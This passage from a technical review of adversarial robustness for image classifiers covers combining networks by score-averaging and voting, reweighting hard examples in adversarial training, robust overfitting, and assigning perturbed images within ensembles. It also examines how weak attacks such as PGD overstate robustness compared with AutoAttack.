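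Adding up the scores of three networks trained with the same method raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.1 to 56.4 percent for TRADES and from 54.9 to 55.7 percent for MART. These gains were 2.3 and 0.8 points, compared with 2.5 points for MRBoost with five networks. The set-ups differ too much for a close comparison, but simply combining networks this way could account for much of the boosted networks' gain.

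Adding scores can also fail. When Devvrit and colleagues combined one TRADES network, one MART network and one trained with plain adversarial training, the sum's robust accuracy was only 51.9 percent, lower than the better members achieved alone. On the images the attack produced for the sum, the TRADES and MART networks were still right about two thirds of the time. The third network was right on only 49 percent, and it was often so confidently wrong that it outweighed the other two.

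A majority vote removes this problem, because each network has one vote however confident it is. The attacker has to fool two of the three networks with the same perturbation. Under the strongest attack that Devvrit and colleagues found, the same three networks had a robust accuracy of 57.3 percent when they voted, 2.5 points higher than the best single network. Three TRADES networks gained only 0.8 points from voting. The perturbations that fool different TRADES networks point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.49 between them, compared with only 0.20 between those for a TRADES network and those for a network from plain adversarial training.

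The best vote came from three of seven networks, each trained with a different method. Devvrit and colleagues attacked all 35 trios, and the best one reached 59.8 percent accuracy under attack, against 57.6 for its strongest member. They used a perturbation limit of 0.03, slightly below the usual 8/255 (about 0.0314), which makes the attack a little weaker. Picking the best trio by its test results also inflates the figure somewhat, although the next four were all within 0.7 points.

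### A two-network defence that failed

In 2020 Rafael Pinot and colleagues proposed a defence structured like two rounds of boosting. The first network goes through adversarial training. The second goes through ordinary training on images perturbed to fool the first, much as Schapire's second classifier trained on a stream with extra examples that the first had misclassified. For each test image, the defence picks one of the two networks at random and uses its answer.

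Zhang and colleagues rebuilt this defence on CIFAR-10 with a nine-layer network. Its robust accuracy was 60.72 percent under the attack that Pinot and colleagues had used, but 37.37 percent under a better attack. A single network of the same design with ordinary adversarial training reached 45.08 percent against PGD, so adding the second network had made the defence worse.

The first attack averaged the two networks' scores and ran PGD on the average, but the defence uses only one network at a time. The attacker should therefore try to fool both networks, but the loss on the averaged scores may be high when only one is fooled very badly. The better attack averages the networks' probabilities. Suppose there are two labels, the defence is equally likely to pick either network, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The table shows how far each network's score for the right label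 exceeds its score for the wrong one.

| Perturbation | Network 1 | Network 2 | Loss on averaged scores | Loss on averaged probabilities | Networks fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +2 | −10 | 4.02 | 0.82 | one |
| b | −1 | −1 | 1.31 | 1.31 | both |

An attack that maximises the loss on averaged scores produces perturbation a, against which the defence is still right half of the time, but an attack on averaged probabilities produces b, against which it is always wrong.

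Devvrit and colleagues had faced the same difficulty with majority votes, which have no gradient. When they ran AutoAttack on the summed scores of their three networks, robust accuracy was 65.2 percent. When each step of the attack instead targeted the least confident of the networks that still gave the right label, robust accuracy fell to 57.3 percent. This difference of about eight points between two uses of the same attack is larger than any gain from boosting or voting in these experiments.

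MRBoost averages the scores of its members, so AutoAttack could run on it directly, but Zhang and colleagues tested their boosted ensembles only with PGD. They ran both attacks on single networks, and for most training methods AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy three to five points lower than PGD did. MRBoost's 54.42 percent would probably fall by a similar amount under AutoAttack, and its lead of about two points over a large network might grow or shrink.

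The network figures above date from 2020 to 2022. In 2020, the best public CIFAR-10 network trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of 56.2 percent under AutoAttack, according to Devvrit and colleagues. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74 percent with a single, much larger network trained on huge numbers of synthetic images. That gain of about 18 points compares with the 2.5 points that five rounds of MRBoost added under a weaker attack.

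## Weighting and assigning vulnerable examples without boosting rounds

Methods can emphasize hard examples, as boosting does, without training networks in sequence. Some weight the images unequally while adversarially training a single network. Others train all members of an ensemble together and decide which member learns from which perturbed image.

### Three weighting rules

Let $p(x)$ be the network's probabilities for a clean image $x$, $p_y(x)$ its probability for the right label, and $x'$ the perturbed image that PGD finds. TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, trains on the clean image and adds a penalty $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))$. This is the relative entropy between the two sets of probabilities, and it is large when the attack changes the prediction a lot. MART, which Yisen Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains on the perturbed image and gives the penalty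 a weight:

$$L(x',y)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The less probability the network gives the right label of the clean image, the more the penalty counts.

Jingfeng Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, weight the whole loss of each image by how easily an attack succeeds. Their method, GAIRAT, counts the PGD steps $\kappa$, out of at most $K$, that it takes to make the network misclassify the image. The weight is

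$$w=\tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big).$$

With the usual settings $K=10$ and $\lambda=-1$, this simplifies to $1/(1+e^{2(\kappa-4)})$, which is LogitBoost's weight, up to a factor of two, with $\kappa-4$ in place of the score. An image that the network misclassifies before any attack has a weight of almost 1. After the first few steps, each further step that an image survives divides its weight by about seven, and an image that survives all ten has a weight of 0.000006. GAIRAT rescales the weights within each batch to sum to 1. It starts with equal weights, for the first 30 of 100 epochs in one set of experiments, because step counts are not very informative until the network has learned something.

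Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues compare GAIRAT with AdaBoost and explain why GAIRAT counts attack steps instead of using the loss. Adversarial training always trains on images that maximise the loss, so the network learns to avoid large losses everywhere. This makes the loss a less reliable measure of which images are close to the decision boundary.

The step count takes only a few values and depends on the path that PGD happens to follow. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, replaced it with a continuous weight, called VIR:

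$$w=\alpha\,e^{-\gamma\,p_y(x)}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)+\beta .$$

The exponential is large for images that are hard for the network to classify even when clean, and the relative entropy is large for images that the attack changes a lot. The constant $\beta$ ensures that every image still contributes to training. For plain adversarial training, the settings are $\alpha=7$, $\gamma=10$ and $\beta=0.007$.

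The rules differ in how much more weight they give hard examples. Suppose the network gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on one image and still classifies it correctly after all ten PGD steps. On another image, it gives the right label a probability of only 0.2 and is wrong before any attack. If the relative entropy is 0.5 for both, the hard image weighs 8 times as much as the easy one under MART, 65 times as much under VIR and about 160,000 times as much under GAIRAT.

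### GAIRAT under stronger attacks

In the original experiments on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT raised the robust accuracy of a large network under 20-step PGD from 52.0 to 57.8 percent and lowered its clean accuracy by only about one point. Zhang and colleagues, who developed MRBoost, later trained a similar network, a WideResNet-34-10, and tested it with both PGD and AutoAttack. GAIRAT scored 58.99 percent under 20-step PGD, compared with 54.12 percent for plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack it scored only 44.04 percent, about six points below plain adversarial training's 50.13 percent. Longer PGD runs would not have exposed this weakness, since GAIRAT still scored 58.97 percent after 100 steps.

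Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, had already found a much simpler attack that works against GAIRAT. They multiplied the network's output scores by 10 before computing the loss that PGD maximises, and left the rest of PGD unchanged. GAIRAT's robust accuracy fell from 53.76 to 43.89 percent. Against a network with plain adversarial training, the same change weakened the attack, and robust accuracy rose from 46.73 to 52.61 percent.

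Multiplying all scores by 10 never changes which label has the highest score, so it can matter only through the gradient. If $z_k$ is the score of label $k$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,\nabla_x(z_k-z_y).$$

The gradient mixes directions towards each wrong label in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the right label has a score of 1, the closest wrong label 0.9 and the other eight wrong labels 0. Only 24 percent of the mixture points towards the label that is about to overtake the right one. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises this to 99.9 percent. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so unless someone rescales the scores, it uses most of its limited perturbation on labels that are far behind.

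This probably explains GAIRAT's results, because the scaling helps only if a network's scores are close together. Gao, Liu and colleagues found in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) that GAIRAT gives about four fifths of the training images a weight below 0.2. On those images, training does little to push the right label's score far above the others. Hitaj and colleagues describe the effect as gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients without removing harmful perturbations. MAIL, a 2021 method that weights images by the gap in probability between the right label and the best wrong one, has the same weakness. In tests in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), the robust accuracy of both GAIRAT and MAIL tended to fall as the scaling factor rose from 0.1 to 100.

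Gao and colleagues offer a different explanation, that an image's vulnerability depends on the attack. They compared PGD with the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which maximises the gap between the score of the highest-scoring wrong label and that of the correct label. The 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD were often different from the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW, so weights based on one attack can be too low for images vulnerable to the other. But this can't fully explain the problem, because GAIRAT's robust accuracy under CW still dropped when they trained it on CW examples.

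LRAT, a remedy for GAIRAT's loss of robustness, weights several perturbed versions of each image separately and guarantees every image a minimum total weight. With a ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.60 percent for LRAT, 48.57 for plain adversarial training and 32.57 for GAIRAT. The minimum weight prevented GAIRAT's loss, but reweighting then gave almost no gain over plain adversarial training.

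### What is left of the gains

Fakorede and colleagues trained all the main methods on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10. The table gives robust accuracy in percent and the weight ratio for the two images above.

| Method | Hard image's weight relative to easy one | PGD, 100 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1 | 54.45 | 55.17 | 51.90 |
| GAIRAT | 160,000 | 57.09 | 44.96 | 42.29 |
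| MAIL | depends on its settings | 58.86 | 51.26 | 47.10 |
| VIR | 65 | 59.82 | 56.11 | 51.94 |
| MART | 8, penalty only | 56.45 | 54.52 | 51.21 |
| TRADES | 1 | 54.81 | 56.02 | 53.09 |
| TRADES with VIR | 2, penalty only | 57.56 | 56.92 | 54.55 |

Every weighted method beats its unweighted counterpart under PGD by two to five points. Under AutoAttack, VIR gains nothing over plain adversarial training, and MART is slightly worse. VIR shows the same pattern on three other image data sets, with AutoAttack results within 0.4 points of plain adversarial training.

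In an experiment on a ResNet-18, using only the factor of the VIR weight that emphasizes images with low clean confidence raised robust accuracy under PGD from 51.6 to 54.5 percent but lowered it under AutoAttack from 47.9 to 45.5 percent. Adding the other factor, the relative entropy, raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.2 percent.

TRADES with VIR is the only weighted method with a clear gain, 1.5 points here and 2.7 with a ResNet-18. Its weights are also the gentlest in the table. Part of the gain may come from a larger penalty overall rather than from unequal weights. With VIR, the penalty multiplier is at least 8 for every image, whereas ordinary TRADES used 6 on this network and 4 on the ResNet-18. A fair test would compare it with TRADES at a higher uniform penalty.

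### Do hard or easy images cause robust overfitting?

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images usually peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate. It then falls for the rest of the run, while accuracy on the perturbed training images keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a ResNet-18 reached 52.29 percent accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at its best point but only 44.43 percent after 200 epochs.

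Whether giving hard images more weight can help depends on which images cause the decline. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the easy ones. As the network becomes more robust, more training images withstand the attack, and they argue that these leave the few still-vulnerable images with too little influence on training.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, reached the opposite conclusion. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average loss under attack over a whole training run. They then adversarially trained new networks on only the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest images, with equal numbers from each class. Networks trained on the easiest images did not overfit, those trained on random images did, and training on the hardest images failed altogether. Ordinary training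 on the hardest images still gave reasonable test accuracy, so the failure comes from combining hard images with an attack.

They also estimated an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the bound was 39 times as large after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest. At 2/255 it was 12 times as large. In a simplified model, they could calculate the effect exactly. The data come from pairs of clouds at different distances $r_k$, where close pairs are the hard ones, and a linear classifier trains on a single pair at distance $r$. Its robust error on the whole mixture is

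$$\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r)-\varepsilon\big),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of pair $k$, $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, and $g$ increases with $r$. Training on distant pairs therefore lowers the error everywhere. The advantage over training on close pairs grows with $\varepsilon$, at least while the attack is weak enough that the classifier usually withstands it.

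In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that some of the images with the highest loss are difficult to recognise and may have wrong labels. Two different networks ranked images by loss in a similar order. On 500 images, Kendall's rank coefficient was 0.78, so about 89 percent of pairs were in the same order. GAIRAT would give large weights to these unclear or mislabelled images, the same mistake AdaBoost makes with label noise.

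Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, add an argument for why attacks make hard images disproportionately harder. In a linear model, a correctly classified example at distance $d$ from the boundary affects training roughly in proportion to $1-\sigma(d)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An attack of size 1 raises this from 0.27 to 0.50 for an example at distance 1, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 for one at distance 4. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the network's robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to climb right after the learning rate cut, just as robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest did not change. They conclude that the network can fit the hard images only by memorising them. Removing hard images partway through training improved test accuracy, more so in adversarial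 than in ordinary training.

Yu and colleagues removed images according to their current loss and found evidence that easy images contribute to overfitting. Removing small-loss images from the start of training prevented overfitting, while removing large-loss images just before overfitting began did not.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups define difficulty differently. An image that has a high loss for 100 passes and is then memorised counts as hard in Liu and colleagues' ranking, which averages over the run, but Yu and colleagues would count it as a small-loss image once it is memorised. They also found that most of the overfitting came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate was cut, and much less came from images that had been easy all along. Both sets of experiments are therefore consistent with the idea that late memorisation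 of fairly hard images causes the overfitting. Removing the large-loss images didn't help Yu and colleagues, which is still somewhat awkward for this reading unless the remaining images of middling difficulty were enough to cause overfitting. Liu and colleagues' results with random images suggest that they can be.

### Remedies that limit fitting

Yu and colleagues tried to stop the network from fitting any image too closely. On CIFAR-10, their method, MLCAT, changes the training when an image's loss falls below 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 22 percent for the right label. One version multiplies the loss back up to 1.5, so an image with a loss of 0.15 counts ten times as much. The other shifts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss on these images, then computes the training step at the shifted parameters. The table gives a ResNet-18's robust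 accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Method | PGD, best point | PGD, end of training | AutoAttack, best point | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| MLCAT, scaled loss | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| MLCAT, shifted parameters | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

Scaling the loss gives more weight to easy images, the reverse of what GAIRAT does, and creates the same illusion of robustness on a larger scale. Accuracy rises by nearly five points under PGD but falls by twenty under AutoAttack. Weighting losses unequally seems risky in either direction. Shifting the parameters does not change the image weights, and it gives a real gain of 2.7 points at its best. It also reduces the number of images with small losses, as Yu and colleagues intended. According to *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*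 (2022), about 20 percent of the training images end up with a loss below 0.5 under this version, compared with more than 40 percent under plain adversarial training.

Liu and colleagues directly tested favouring easy images by weighting each image in proportion to the probability the network gave its correct label under attack. In a fast form of adversarial training that reuses old perturbations, this weighting raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48 to 46.15 percent. Replacing the fixed labels with a moving average of the network's own predictions raised it to 51.17 percent. Hard images still had some value, since adding images from easiest to hardest improved the results as long as training stopped early.

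*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) also favours easier images, weighting each by $e^{-\beta f}$, where $f$ measures how badly the network does on the perturbed image. If $f$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\beta=1$, this is the rule of Liu and colleagues. According to the paper, the rule reduces robust overfitting, but a large $\beta$ drives the weights of the hard images to nearly zero. Training then relies on only the easiest images, which defeats the purpose of adversarial training.

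Lee and colleagues change the labels instead. Label smoothing lowers the target for the recorded label from 100 percent and spreads the difference over the other labels. Their method lowers the target in proportion to the image's difficulty, so every image stays in the training set but the network benefits less from memorising a hard one. They regard choosing a cutoff for removing images as intractable, and this method doesn't need one.

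Giving hard examples more weight may still make sense when the aim is to treat classes evenly. Fakorede and colleagues cite a network with robust accuracy of about 17 percent on cats and 59 percent on ships, whereas ordinary training classifies 89 percent of clean cats and 96 percent of clean ships correctly. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) combines larger weights for the hard classes with labels softened by a different amount for each class. In its experiments, the softened labels markedly reduced overfitting.

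### Sharing out an ensemble's failures

The members of an ensemble need not all train on the same hard examples. Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, train each member on perturbed images that fool it. Another member trains to keep classifying such an image correctly if it already does, and otherwise trains to spread its probability evenly over all labels.

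Suppose an ensemble has two members and ten labels, and the first member gives the right label a probability of 0.7. If the second gives 0.1 to every label, the average for the right label is 0.4 and no wrong label can exceed 0.2. If the second instead gives 0.9 to a wrong label, that label wins with an average of at least 0.45.

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, divide the images more sharply. Their method, iGAT, starts from an ensemble of eight small ResNet-20 networks that an existing method has already trained. PGD attacks the combined output of all eight, which finds perturbations that are hard for the ensemble as a whole. Each perturbed image then goes to a single member. For this, iGAT ranks the members by the probability they give the right label and draws one at random. The member with rank $r$ has a chance of

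$$\frac{2^{8-r}}{255},$$

which is 50 percent for the best member, 25 percent for the second best and 0.4 percent for the worst.

iGAT also adds a penalty on images that the ensemble misclassifies:

$$-\ln\Big(1-\max_{k,j}\,h^j_k(x)\Big),$$

where $h^j_k(x)$ is the probability that member $j$ gives to label $k$. If the most confident member gives some label 0.5, the penalty is 0.7, and at 0.99 it is 4.6. Deng and Mu want to restrain the member that is most confidently wrong. As written, however, the maximum also covers the right label, so the penalty can fall on a member that is confidently correct while the others outvote it.

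A theorem about pairs of nearby examples from different classes supports the assignment rule. It shows that two combined networks make fewer errors on such pairs than one, provided each network is already acceptable on them. The rule sends an image to a member that handles it fairly well, which is meant to preserve that condition. The theorem covers only two members, each a simple fully connected network.

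Deng and Mu provide more direct evidence from an experiment in which they changed one part of the method at a time. They started from an ensemble trained with ADP, which rewards members for making different predictions. This ensemble had a robust accuracy of 39.63 percent on CIFAR-10 under PGD. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs.

| Which member gets the image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD |
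|---|---|---|
| Mostly the members that do best on it | 84.96 | 46.25 |
| Always the best member | 83.51 | 44.21 |
| A random member | 83.05 | 42.60 |
| Mostly the members that do worst on it | 82.45 | 41.31 |
| Mostly the best members, without the penalty | 83.45 | 42.32 |

Assigning images to the members that are already better at them beats random assignment by 3.7 points and the reverse rule by 4.9. The penalty matters just as much, because this rule without the penalty does no better than random assignment with it.

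This is weaker evidence against boosting's focus on past failures than it first appears, because all five versions emphasise the current ensemble's failures. They all train on images that PGD perturbed to fool it, and differ in whether each member trains on the images it does worst on. In AdaBoost, a new member instead concentrates on the examples that earlier members missed, and the earlier members stay fixed. Sending images to the members that do worst on them is closer to GAIRAT, where one network trains hardest on its own mistakes.

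A plausible reason this works badly when all members train together is that a small network that concentrates on its worst images can become less accurate on the images it used to handle, and no frozen predecessor makes up for the loss. Clean accuracy in the table is lowest when images go to the worst members, which fits this explanation. Deng and Mu did not test it directly, for example by freezing some members.

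They also ran these comparisons only on ADP and only under PGD, the attack that made GAIRAT look good, but they did test the complete method with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, iGAT raised the robust accuracy of ADP from 35.53 to 40.36 percent and that of SoE from 32.68 to 34.50 percent. The gains for the other two ensembles, DVERGE and CLDL, were 0.3 points or less. On CIFAR-100, three of the four ensembles gained between 0.3 and 1.3 points and CLDL lost 1.2. The best of these ensembles on CIFAR-10 is still well below the roughly 48 percent that a single ResNet-18 reaches with plain adversarial training, although the ResNet-18 has about five times as many parameters as the eight ResNet-20s combined.
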